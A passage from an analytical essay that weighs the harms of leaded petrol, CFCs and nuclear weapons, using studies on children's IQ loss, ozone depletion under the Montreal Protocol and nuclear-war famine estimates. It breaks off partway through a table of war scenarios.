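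Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the subject by accident while using lead to calculate the age of the Earth. Lead from the surrounding air and dust kept spoiling his samples, so he had to build an exceptionally clean laboratory. In 1965 he estimated how much lead would reach people without industry, and concluded that Americans carried roughly 100 times the natural amount. Later research suggests the gap was wider. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) puts pre-industrial blood lead at 0.016 μg/dL. The average for American children in the late 1970s was more than 800 times that.

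So Kehoe had mistaken normal lead levels for natural ones. Patterson's finding removed the main reason for presuming that ordinary exposure was safe, but an unnatural amount of lead could still have been harmless, so researchers had to look for evidence of harm.

### Needleman's teeth

Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist, wanted to compare children who had absorbed a lot of lead with children who had absorbed little. A blood test mostly shows recent exposure, because lead stays in the blood for only about a month. Lead stays in teeth longer, so he asked first- and second-grade pupils in two towns near Boston for the baby teeth they were losing, and 2,335 children gave at least one. He measured the lead in the teeth and selected children from the top and bottom tenths. Psychologists who didn't know which group a child belonged to then tested 58 children with high lead and 100 with low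 lead.

In his 1979 paper, the high-lead children had an average IQ of 102.1, against 106.6 for the low-lead children. Teachers had also rated 2,146 children without knowing their lead levels. The more lead a child's teeth contained, the more often the teacher described that child as distractible, disorganised or unable to follow simple directions. This trend held across the whole range of exposure, and none of the children had obvious lead poisoning.

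Poverty could confound the result, because poorer children more often live in old houses beside busy roads and may do worse in tests for reasons unrelated to lead. Needleman recorded 39 other facts about the children and their families, such as the mother's IQ, and adjusted for those on which the two groups differed most. Two psychologists who had been expert witnesses for companies in a lead case later accused him of manipulating the analysis. A university hearing board cleared him of misconduct in 1992.

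Better evidence has come since. Ritter (2026), in *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*, summarises a 2005 analysis by Bruce Lanphear and colleagues that combined data on 1,333 children from seven groups. They found losses even in children whose blood lead had never exceeded 7.5 μg/dL, less than a tenth of Kehoe's threshold. Other researchers have used natural experiments, in which a new law or an accident changes exposure for reasons unconnected with family background. Chen and colleagues cite five such studies that allow a direct comparison with ordinary methods, and the natural experiments gave larger effects on cognition. If poverty explained the link, one would expect smaller effects. Ordinary methods probably understate the harm because a single blood test measures long-term exposure badly, and this random error makes a real relationship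 look weaker.

### Taking the lead out

American regulators acted before Needleman published. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which opened in 1970, acted partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers needed to meet limits on other exhaust gases. It also had a health case, but this was disputed. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the health rule as newly hired EPA staff, say the agency read the Clean Air Act as allowing precautions without irrefutable proof of harm. Many public health scientists opposed them, partly because they feared that petrol would distract attention from lead paint.

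Industry resisted harder. A lobbyist offered Hanson a job at a much higher salary, and a delegation told the head of the EPA that lead was an essential mineral for growth. Witnesses at the hearings warned that as many as 50 refineries might close. In the end one small, old refinery closed, supposedly because of the rules.

The health rule came out in December 1973. Catalytic converters became compulsory on new cars in 1975, and by January 1986 the United States had banned most lead additives (Mielke, Gonzales and Powell, 2019, *Curtailing Lead Aerosols*). A complete ban for road vehicles followed in 1996. The Soviet Union had begun removing lead in the late 1960s, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

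American children's average blood lead fell from 13.7 to 3.2 μg/dL between 1976 and 1994, according to *Diabetes and Exposure to Environmental Lead (Pb)*. Removing lead from petrol was only one cause. *Testing Homes for Potential Sources of Lead Exposure* also mentions the 1978 ban on lead paint in homes and the end of lead solder in food cans in 1991. But countries removed lead from petrol at different times, and Angrand and colleagues found that in most of them blood lead fell as the lead in petrol did.

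In Mumbai, the lead in each litre of petrol roughly halved between 1985 and 1995, but petrol sales doubled, so the total amount of lead hardly changed. Blood lead barely moved either, as one would expect if petrol were the main source. Christchurch in New Zealand fits this explanation less well, because blood lead there fell between 1978 and 1984 with no change in the lead content of petrol. Either other sources were shrinking or laboratories were getting better at measuring blood lead.

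### From petrol to 824 million IQ points

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates how far lead had lowered the intelligence of Americans alive in 2015. It starts with national surveys that tested the blood of 11,616 children aged 1 to 5 between 1976 and 2016.

No comparable surveys exist for earlier years, so they predicted blood lead from the amount of lead that went into petrol. Using data for 1976 to 1993, they fitted an equation for the share of children below 5 μg/dL:

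share = 0.87 − 0.00000794 × L + 0.0000000000177 × L²

L is the yearly consumption of lead in petrol, apparently in tons. In the early 1970s American cars emitted about 200,000 tons a year. Putting that in gives 0.87 − 1.59 + 0.71, or about −0.01. A share can't be negative, but the result implies that almost no child had a blood lead level below 5. With L at 50,000, the share is about 52%. They fitted similar equations for the other levels of blood lead and applied them to every year from 1940 to 1975.

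Next they combined these shares with the number of people from each birth year who were still alive in 2015. In early childhood, more than 170 million Americans, over half the population, had been above 5 μg/dL, the level that called for medical follow-up in 2015.

To turn blood lead into IQ, they adapted a conversion from Gould (2009), in *Childhood Lead Poisoning*, which in turn rests on Lanphear's pooled data. Gould's rates are about 0.51 IQ points for each μg/dL between 2 and 10, 0.19 for each between 10 and 20, and 0.11 for each above that. A child at 17.5 therefore loses 8 × 0.51 for the first stretch and 7.5 × 0.19 for the next, about 5.5 points in all. Applying these rates to the middle of each band (and assuming 32.5 for the open-ended top one) gives an approximate version of the whole calculation:

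| Blood lead in early childhood (μg/dL) | Americans alive in 2015 (millions) | IQ points lost per person | Total lost (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 130.8 | 0.3 | 34 |
| 5 to 10 | 71.0 | 2.8 | 200 |
| 10 to 15 | 45.0 | 4.6 | 206 |
| 15 to 20 | 29.0 | 5.5 | 160 |
| 20 to 25 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 98 |
| 25 to 30 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 36 |
| 30 and over | 4.7 | 7.4 | 35 |

The total is about 770 million points. McFarland and colleagues got 824 million, presumably because their conversion table differs a little from these rounded rates. Their figure averages 2.6 points per person, and 5.9 for people born between 1966 and 1970.

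More than half of the loss in the table occurred in people with blood lead below 15 μg/dL, and less than 5% in the most heavily poisoned group. Treating only the worst cases would have missed nearly all of it. Holtcamp (2012) writes in *Brain Tax* that researchers often call an effect "clinically insignificant" because it hardly matters to one child, although it may add up to a large burden across millions of children.

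McFarland and colleagues gave their total as 824,097,690, but the estimate is nowhere near accurate to nine digits. People born between 1961 and 1975 account for about two-fifths of it, and their blood lead was predicted from petrol use, which is reliable only if the two were related in the same way before 1976 as afterwards. The total also leaves out everyone who had died by 2015 and everyone born before 1940, so in that respect it is too low.

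McFarland and colleagues' estimate of 824 million points also includes losses from lead in paint, pipes and food, since a blood test can't show where the lead came from. Ritter attributes all 824 million points to leaded petrol, which overstates petrol's part in the estimate, though it was the dominant source. As a rough guide to petrol's share, applying Gould's rates to the fall in blood lead from 13.7 to 3.2 μg/dL gives a gain of about 4.2 points per child, but not all of that fall was due to petrol. Mills and Peckham cite a gain of 2 to 5 points from removing petrol lead.

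### Deaths, and whose lead caused them

Lead also raises blood pressure and damages arteries, so it kills adults. The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates deaths by cause, attributed 0.90 million deaths to lead in 2019, up from 0.53 million in 1990 (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *Trends in global burden of diseases attributable to lead exposure*). About 0.85 million of the 2019 deaths were from heart disease and stroke. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana estimated 5.5 million such deaths for the same year, about six times as many (2023, *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults*).

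The two estimates differ mainly because they count different ways that lead can kill. *Chronic lead exposure and burden of cardiovascular disease during 1990–2019* (Dang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the 2019 study estimated how much lead had built up in people's bones, how much this raised their blood pressure, and how many deaths the increase caused. This method misses deaths in which lead hardened the arteries without raising blood pressure. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana instead used the relationship between blood lead and cardiovascular deaths by any route.

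The estimate of 0.85 million deaths is therefore probably too low, but 5.5 million could still be wrong. About 18.6 million people died of cardiovascular disease in 2019, so the higher estimate attributes roughly 30% of those deaths to lead, compared with under 5% for the lower one. The higher estimate also relies on estimated blood lead levels for many countries where nobody has taken measurements, as MDedge notes.

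*Global burden of cardiovascular disease attributable to lead exposure* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2021 revision of the Global Burden of Disease study raised its own figure to 1.48 million cardiovascular deaths. The uncertainty range runs from −0.18 million to 3.08 million. The negative end means that, by that model's standards, the evidence doesn't quite rule out an effect of zero, not that lead is thought to prevent heart attacks. Anyone who quotes one of these numbers should give the range too.

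The Global Burden of Disease study undercounts lost intelligence. *Applying methods of the global burden of diseases, injuries, and risk factors* explains that the study counted a loss of IQ only when it pushed someone below a cut-off for disability, initially 70. Suppose 1,000 children with an average IQ of 100 and the usual spread of scores each lose 3 points. The number below 70 rises from about 23 to 36. The method counts 13 more disabled children and leaves out the points lost by the other 987. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana count every point and estimate that children under five lost 765 million in a single year.

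These global figures cover lead from every source, yet people often quote them as if petrol were responsible. By 2019 almost every country had stopped selling leaded petrol for cars. AFP (2023) quoted Larsen as saying that researchers were "still a little in the dark" about how much each source contributes. It also reported that an environmental group had found high rates of lead contamination in cookware, paint, cosmetics and toys in 25 developing countries. Other sources, according to Chen and colleagues, include coal smoke, adulterated spices and careless recycling of car batteries, which now use about 85% of the lead the world produces.

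Leaded petrol still contributes to today's lead deaths, however. Lead stays in bone for decades, so someone who died in 2019 may have absorbed much of hers from traffic in the 1970s. It also stays in soil, and Chen and colleagues report that old petrol lead still makes up 30% to 40% of the lead in London's air. But it would be indefensible to multiply 0.9 million deaths by the 99 years from 1922 to 2021 and conclude that leaded petrol killed 89 million people. That calculation attributes one year's deaths from all sources of lead to petrol alone, and assumes the same number died every year, even in the 1920s, when few people owned cars.

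### What has come to light since the bans

Hair samples spanning a century provide an independent check on the blood tests. In *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*, Cerling, Fernandez and Smith (2026) collected recent hair from people around Salt Lake City, along with childhood locks that they or their families had kept. Average lead fell about 100-fold, from 60.5 parts per million in the 1960s to 49.7 in the 1970s, 14.9 in the 1980s and 0.5 in 2020 to 2024.

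The study has only 47 samples, from families known for living unusually long, and two large lead smelters operated nearby until around 1972, so it can't measure the effect of petrol alone. But the timing suggests that removing lead from petrol caused part of the fall, since hair lead was still high in the 1970s, after the smelters had mostly shut, and fell steeply in the 1980s as refiners took the lead out.

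Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel. The usual grade has "low lead" in its name but contains about 0.56 grams per litre, nearly as much as American car petrol did before 1970. Mills and Peckham describe a study of more than a million children in Michigan. Those living within a kilometre of an airport were 25% more likely to have blood lead above 5 μg/dL than those living more than four kilometres away. In Britain, about 370,000 homes lie within four kilometres of an airfield that such aircraft use. At least 59% of the British fleet could already use some kind of unleaded fuel, but only 12 of 107 airfields sold it. The American aviation regulator approved a 100-octane unleaded fuel in 2021, and in 2023 the EPA formally concluded that lead from these aircraft endangers public health.

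### Compared with which fuel?

The net effect of leaded petrol depends on what drivers would have used instead. Its benefit looks large if the alternative is an engine that knocks, but ethanol could have replaced some of the lead. In 1970 Americans burned about 89 billion gallons of petrol. A blend with 15% ethanol would have taken some 13 billion gallons of alcohol, and making that from maize would have needed more than the country's whole harvest that year. Ethanol could have replaced a much larger share of the lead in the 1920s, when there were fewer cars. By 1970 the realistic alternative was some ethanol, more intensive refining and engines with slightly lower compression. This alternative had harms too, because refining can raise the amount of benzene, which causes cancer, in petrol.

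The real benefit of leaded petrol, then, was that it was cheaper. Suppose it saved drivers 5 cents a gallon in 1970, which is about a seventh of the pump price and probably an overestimate. They would have saved about $4.5 billion a year, or $22 per American. About 4.2 million people alive in 2015 were born in each year of the late 1960s, and they lost an average of 5.9 IQ points to lead, or nearly 25 million points for each birth year. If petrol caused only half of that loss, the saving outweighed it only if an IQ point was worth less than about $360.

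It was worth more. Economists usually estimate that losing an IQ point lowers a person's earnings by at least 1%. On an average wage of around $6,000, that is $60 a year, or $360 over six years. The present value of a child's loss is smaller because children don't start work for many years, but over a 40-year career, discounted at 3% a year, it still comes to about $770.

The case for leaded fuel was stronger for some uses. It gave Allied fighter planes more power in the Second World War, and ethanol would have been a poor substitute because it holds less energy. But supplying warplanes didn't require adding lead to the petrol sold for family cars.

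Leaded petrol on American roads did about twice as much harm as good, even on assumptions that mostly favour it and before counting any deaths. That is enough to refute the claim that technological progress always leads to flourishing. It does much less to weaken the claim that progress does more good than harm overall, because even a loss of 2.6 IQ points per person is small compared with a fall in child mortality from more than a third to under 4%.

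## Judging a harm that was stopped: CFCs

CFCs, the other product that made Midgley famous, are harder to judge than leaded petrol because governments banned them before they had done most of the damage they could have. Someone judging them could count the harm they actually did, the harm they would have done if nobody had intervened, or an amount in between that depends on how likely intervention was.

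Judging a product by its outcome and judging it by its expected harm at launch can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose a product brings benefits of 10 and does harm of 4 before people ban it, for a net effect of +6. Without the ban, the harm would have been 100. If the ban had one chance in ten of failing, the expected harm at launch was 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 100 = 13.6. That is more than the benefit, so the product was a bad bet even though it turned out well. Researchers have estimated both the harm CFCs did and the harm avoided, but they have no comparable estimate of the chance that the remedy would have come too late.

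### Safe in the kitchen

Most electric refrigerators of the 1920s circulated ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, all of which are poisonous, and the seals often leaked. Ammonia and sulphur dioxide have a smell that drives people out of the room, but methyl chloride smells only faintly. In 1929 doctors in Chicago reported that methyl chloride had poisoned 29 people, ten of whom died. After reading that a leaking refrigerator had killed a family in Berlin, Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard designed one with no moving parts to wear out.

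In 1928 Midgley's team looked for a refrigerant that would neither burn nor poison anyone. They chose dichlorodifluoromethane, or CFC-12, a molecule of one carbon, two chlorine and two fluorine atoms. Midgley presented it to American chemists in 1930 by breathing in a lungful and blowing out a candle with it. Unlike his misleading stunt with tetraethyl lead, this was a fair test of the two dangers people knew about, flammability and toxicity.

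Manufacturers went on to use CFCs in air conditioners, insulating foam and spray cans. By the early 1970s more than half of the supply went into spray cans, although another propellant or a hand pump would usually have worked just as well. Much of the later danger therefore came from a use that had little benefit.

### How chlorine destroys ozone

In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock took an extremely sensitive detector he had invented for such gases on a voyage to Antarctica. He found CFC-11, a close relative of CFC-12, in the air all the way. The amounts suggested that nearly all the CFC-11 ever made was still in the atmosphere. Lovelock thought it harmless. F. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, wondered where it would end up, and in 1973 he and his colleague Mario Molina began to investigate.

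Rowland's Nobel lecture describes three processes that remove most gases from the lower atmosphere. Visible sunlight breaks up coloured gases, rain washes out those that dissolve, and oxidation destroys almost every compound with a carbon-hydrogen bond. CFC-12 escapes all three because it is colourless, barely dissolves in water and contains no hydrogen. The inertness that made it safe in a kitchen also lets it drift for decades, until air currents carry it into the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up. Ultraviolet light there is strong enough to knock off a chlorine atom.

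The stratosphere also holds most of the world's ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that would otherwise burn skin and damage crops. Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* (1974), argued that the freed chlorine would destroy it in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

First the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, forming chlorine monoxide and leaving ordinary oxygen. The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a loose oxygen atom, which produces more ordinary oxygen and frees the chlorine to start again. The net reaction is O₃ + O → 2O₂. Teaching notes from Columbia University estimate that each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules, though other estimates go up to 100,000. The cycle stops when the chlorine forms a compound that doesn't destroy ozone,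 such as hydrogen chloride, which eventually sinks and rains out.

### Why the Antarctic hole was worse than predicted

Molina and Rowland predicted a slow loss of ozone, mostly at high altitude and spread around the world. Estimates of that loss later shrank as chemists measured the reactions more accurately. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected an eventual loss of about 16%, but in 1984 it expected only 2% to 4%. A government that had waited for better science could reasonably have concluded then that the danger was small.

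The following year, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station had fallen sharply. The average for October 1984 was little more than half its level in the early 1970s, according to an American Institute of Physics article. A NASA satellite had also recorded low values, but its software flagged them as probable errors, and NASA was still checking them when Farman's paper came out.

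The models had left out clouds. They assumed that most chlorine would sit in two harmless compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which hardly react with each other as gases. In the Antarctic winter, however, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex isolates the air over the continent. The air cools below about −78°C and thin clouds form even in the very dry stratosphere. The two compounds react readily on the surfaces of the cloud particles:

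HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

Chlorine gas (Cl₂) builds up in the dark, and when the sun returns in spring, its light suddenly splits the gas into atoms that attack ozone. The second step of Molina and Rowland's cycle is slow then, because weak sunlight produces few free oxygen atoms. But chlorine monoxide becomes so plentiful that its molecules pair up, and sunlight breaks the pairs and releases the chlorine. The rate of pairing depends on the square of the concentration, so doubling the concentration quadruples the rate. This helps explain how a gradual rise in chlorine produced such an abrupt loss of ozone.

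Molina and Rowland were therefore right that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone, but wrong about where and how fast. The atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed in 1986 that clouds played a role, and research flights over Antarctica in 1987 found strong evidence that chlorine was responsible for the ozone loss there.

### How industry came round to a ban

The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans from 1978 as a precaution. But other uses grew, and according to the AIP article, world production stayed at about 1 million tons a year from 1974 to 1990.

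DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. Meanwhile it argued that the theory was unproven. Around 1980, when further American regulation began to look unlikely, it largely gave up its search for substitutes. In 1986 the industry's main American lobby group accepted the idea of international limits. DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

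Governments had agreed in the Vienna Convention of March 1985 to cooperate on research, without promising any cuts. On 16 September 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, although scientists hadn't yet settled what was causing the ozone hole. The treaty required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. It gave developing countries ten more years and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

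Halving emissions was far too small a cut to stop CFC-12 from building up. The atmosphere held roughly 9 million tons of it in 1987, and about 1%, or 90,000 tons, broke down each year. People were releasing about 450,000 tons a year. Half of that, 225,000 tons, was still more than the amount breaking down, so the total would have kept rising. Holding the total steady required a cut of around 80%, and reducing it required a larger one.

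DuPont kept resisting faster cuts until 1988. In early March its chairman told three US senators that the evidence didn't show a need for dramatic reductions. Later that month a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had also thinned over the populated northern hemisphere, and nine days later the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. The timing suggests that the evidence influenced the decision. But CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and a worldwide ban would create a market for substitutes that few other firms could make, so keeping its 1975 promise cost the company relatively little.

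The treaty's members can speed up the cuts for chemicals already on its list without every country ratifying the change. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries switch. In 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

In 1996, Harry Slaper and colleagues calculated how these revisions would affect skin cancer incidence in the United States and north-west Europe. They found that incidence would quadruple by 2100 with no treaty and double under the 1987 terms. Under the 1992 terms, it would peak around 2060 at almost 10% above normal.

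### The world avoided

The best-known estimate of what the treaty prevented comes from Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* In their computer model, chemistry, temperature and winds affect one another, so losing ozone cools the stratosphere, which in turn changes the chemistry. They let production of ozone-destroying chemicals grow by 3% a year without limit and compared the outcome with a run that followed the treaty.

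In the simulation without regulation, the world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero by 2058. Newman and colleagues attribute the collapse to cooling, which triggered the kind of surface reactions that now occur only at the poles. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin had more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes. According to NASA Earth Observatory, people in a city such as Washington would have been sunburned in about five minutes.

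The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. That is roughly one death for every 190 cases, because most skin cancers are treatable. Using another model, Arjan van Dijk and colleagues (2013) estimated that by 2030 the treaty would be preventing about 2 million cases a year worldwide.

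CFCs also trap heat, thousands of times as much per kilogram as carbon dioxide. IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, puts the warming avoided by the original controls at up to 1°C by 2050. Paul Young and colleagues (2021) estimated about 2.5°C by 2100. Roughly 0.8°C of that is because intense ultraviolet radiation would have stunted plants, leaving more carbon dioxide in the air.

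All these figures depend on assumptions about what would otherwise have happened. If production had grown 3% a year, it would have been about 15 times its 1974 level by 2065. Real production was flat for 16 years before the treaty took full effect, largely because Molina and Rowland's warning had turned buyers and regulators against spray cans. Growth of 3% is therefore not an absurd assumption for a world in which nobody acted on the warning. But in the model, CFC makers keep expanding even while the tropical ozone layer disappears. People would surely have intervened at some point. They would also have spent less time in the sun, so fewer of them would have got cancer, though life outdoors would have been much worse.

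A delay is a more realistic alternative than permanent inaction. Ten more years at 1 million tons a year would have added 10 million tons of CFCs to the roughly 20 million that manufacturers had made by 1990. That would have deepened the holes and postponed recovery by decades, but would not have destroyed two-thirds of the ozone layer.

The avoided cancers are a benefit of the treaty, not of CFCs, because continued CFC use would have caused them.

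### Recovery and new leaks

By 2022 chlorine in the atmosphere had fallen 11.5% from its 1993 peak, and bromine, which also destroys ozone, had fallen 14.5% from its 1999 peak, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Says Ozone Layer Slowly Healing, Hole to Mend by 2066*. The decline is slow because CFC-12 lasts about a century in the air. The 2022 assessment by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels around 2040 in most of the world, 2045 in the Arctic and 2066 in the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives a later date for the Antarctic, the 2070s.

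Single years are a poor guide to recovery. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, with a maximum shortfall of 36.7 million tons of ozone, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring and covered 27.1 million square kilometres at its greatest extent. UNEP's Ozone Secretariat attributes its large size mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) says the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air still held as much ozone-destroying material as in 2000.

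Enforcing the ban has required monitoring. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that atmospheric CFC-11 had been falling only half as fast since 2012 as in the decade before. CFC-11 breaks down at a known rate, so the slower fall meant somebody was releasing more. They put the increase at about 13,000 tons a year, although countries were reporting almost no production. Investigators from an environmental group found Chinese foam makers who admitted they used CFC-11 because it was cheap. Air measurements in South Korea and Japan then traced 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

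Another source is legal. The treaty doesn't limit ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because regulators assumed that hardly any would escape. Reimann and colleagues (2026) estimate that 3.6% of production typically escapes, about seven times the usual assumption of 0.5%. Without new controls, these leaks could delay recovery in the mid-latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11). In November 2025 the treaty's members postponed a decision on the matter (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

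Chemists first replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which contain hydrogen, so most of their molecules break down before reaching the stratosphere. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) came next. They contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer, but they trap heat. Over a century, the most common HFC, HFC-134a, warms the planet about 1,400 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

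In 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs by 80% or more over the following decades. The Kigali Amendment had 164 parties by September 2025, and WMO expects it to prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Many new household refrigerators run on isobutane, which is flammable. That is an old kind of hazard, but better engineering has made it acceptable, because the refrigerator holds only a small amount in a sealed system.

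### What CFCs cost in the end

The actual net effect of CFCs depended on how they were used. Ten deaths among Chicago's 3.4 million people would correspond to about 24,000 a year among 8 billion, and probably more with today's refrigerator ownership, since few homes had refrigerators in 1929. Skin cancer now kills roughly 130,000 people a year, so a 10% excess, the peak in Slaper's calculation, would add about 13,000 deaths. On this crude comparison, CFCs in refrigerators may have saved more people than they killed. But engineers would probably have made the older refrigerants much safer eventually, and the comparison leaves out cataracts, crop damage and warming. CFCs in spray cans replaced nothing as dangerous, so their harm almost certainly exceeded their benefit.

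This tally would look much worse if the ban had come later, so whether CFCs were a good bet depends on why the ban came when it did. One reading is that societies correct their errors. Two chemists identified the danger 11 years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Governments acted while the science was still incomplete, strengthened an inadequate treaty within three years and later agreed to cut the substitutes too. When CFC-11 emissions rose again, scientists noticed and the Chinese authorities cracked down. So many successes are hard to attribute to chance, but few people foresaw them. Richard Stolarski, who had worked on chlorine and ozone since the early 1970s and helped to build the world-avoided model, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the treaty to work so well.

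Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, gave the best argument that the world avoided worse damage by luck in his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (Crutzen, 1995). He argued that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of chlorine compounds, an ozone hole would have opened everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. Before 1974, nobody had considered what either element might do to the stratosphere, so he thought humanity had been very lucky.

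Atom for atom, bromine destroys ozone about 50 times as effectively as chlorine. Most chlorine in the stratosphere stays in harmless compounds until polar clouds release it, but sunlight easily breaks down the equivalent bromine compounds, so bromine stays active without clouds. By 1980, about when the Antarctic hole began to form, CFCs had added roughly 1.2 parts per billion of chlorine to the air. They had passed a fiftieth of that, 0.024 parts per billion, by the mid-1950s. If bromine compounds had sold as well and lasted as long as CFCs, comparable damage could have begun some twenty years before Molina and Rowland's paper.

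Manufacturers had good reason, however, to prefer chlorine for a cheap product such as a spray can, because bromine is scarcer and more expensive. Some bromine compounds also break down sooner than CFCs. But firms did use bromine where it worked better, as in the halons they sold for fire extinguishers. Aircraft still carry one of these halons because nothing else works well enough, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Chlorine's lower cost therefore protected the ozone layer from greater damage, though nobody had chosen chlorine for that reason.

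Scientists had been measuring ozone from the ground since the 1920s, so they could have noticed the loss in the 1950s. They would have struggled to explain it, because Lovelock's detector dates from 1957 and the first papers on chlorine's reactions with stratospheric ozone appeared in 1974. With bromine, they would have started looking for a cause after the damage was widespread, and any gas already in the air would have gone on destroying ozone for years or decades after a ban.

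Once chemists had identified the danger, competent institutions and fairly cheap substitutes contributed much to the response. This part of the history supports the claim that societies can correct a technology's harms. Identifying the danger in time depended far more on luck. The first warning came 46 years after the invention of CFC-12, which was soon enough only because chlorine is a relatively weak destroyer of ozone. Midgley's team had tested for toxicity and flammability, but no test available in 1928 could have shown how much time there was to discover the danger.

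## Judging a harm that has not happened yet: nuclear weapons

Most of the harm nuclear weapons could do would come from a war that nobody has fought. Researchers could measure lead in children's teeth and chlorine in the stratosphere, but they can only estimate how likely a nuclear war is and how many people it would kill. Multiplying the two estimates gives the expected number of deaths. If a war would kill 1 billion people and has a 0.1% chance of starting in any year, that number is 1 million a year, even though the actual number in almost every year is zero. Anyone who defends the weapons has to show that they prevent at least that much harm, most plausibly by preventing other wars.

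### Deaths so far

The bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed between about 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year. The lower figure comes from American estimates made soon after the war, and the higher one from Japanese-led research in the 1970s. The estimates differ so widely mainly because nobody knows how many soldiers, labourers and refugees were in the two cities. In a study that has followed a large group of survivors since 1950, researchers attributed about 850 of some 17,400 solid cancers by 1998 to radiation from the bombs, which is fewer than people often suppose.

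The net effect of the two bombings depends on how the war would otherwise have ended. Defenders of the bombings argue that they made an invasion of Japan unnecessary, at a time when the war was killing large numbers of people every month across occupied Asia. But the Soviet Union declared war on Japan two days after Hiroshima, which may have been enough to make Japan surrender, and an official American survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 anyway. The United States could also destroy cities without atomic bombs. Its firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed about 100,000 people.

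Governments went on to explode more than 500 nuclear devices in the atmosphere, the last in 1980. Most people received a tiny dose of radiation from the fallout, so the death toll, like the IQ loss from lead, is estimated by multiplying a small average harm by a huge population. In 1993 the United Nations committee on radiation put people's combined dose by 2200 at roughly 7 million person-sieverts. (A person-sievert is one sievert, a unit of radiation's biological effect, shared among any number of people.) At the usual rate of about 5 fatal cancers per 100 person-sieverts, that comes to about 350,000 deaths. A physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons estimated 430,000 deaths by 2000 and 2.4 million eventually, because carbon-14 from the tests will remain radioactive for thousands of years.

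These estimates assume that risk stays proportional to dose, however small the dose. Nobody can check this directly, because 350,000 cancer deaths over two centuries would be impossible to detect among more than a billion from other causes. The true number is much lower if very small doses do no harm, but it could also be higher. The economist Keith Meyers compared American counties that received more and less fallout from the Nevada tests, and attributed at least 340,000 deaths in the United States alone to the fallout. That is many times the number estimated from radiation models, so something other than fallout may explain part of the difference between the counties.

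Nuclear weapons are not an especially deadly invention if we judge them by the harm they have already done. Even if bombings and tests have killed 1 million people, that averages about 12,000 a year since 1945, far fewer than lead from all sources kills each year now.

### From burning cities to famine

In 2022 Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and her colleagues published the best-known estimate of famine after a nuclear war. In their scenario, the many fires in a bombed city merge into a firestorm, a single blaze whose rising air pulls in wind from all sides. The fires carry soot above the rain clouds that would otherwise wash it out. Sunlight heats the soot, which then rises further, spreads around the world and blocks some of the sunlight for years. The land cools, crops fail, and people starve in countries where no bomb fell.

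Xia and colleagues put six different amounts of soot into a climate model and fed the resulting weather into models of crops and fisheries. Three of their scenarios show the range:

| War | Weapons on urban targets | Power of each (kilotons) | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food by the end of year 2 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest | 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 | 255 |
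| India and Pakistan, largest | 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 | 2,512 |
| United States and allies against Russia | 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 | 5,341 |

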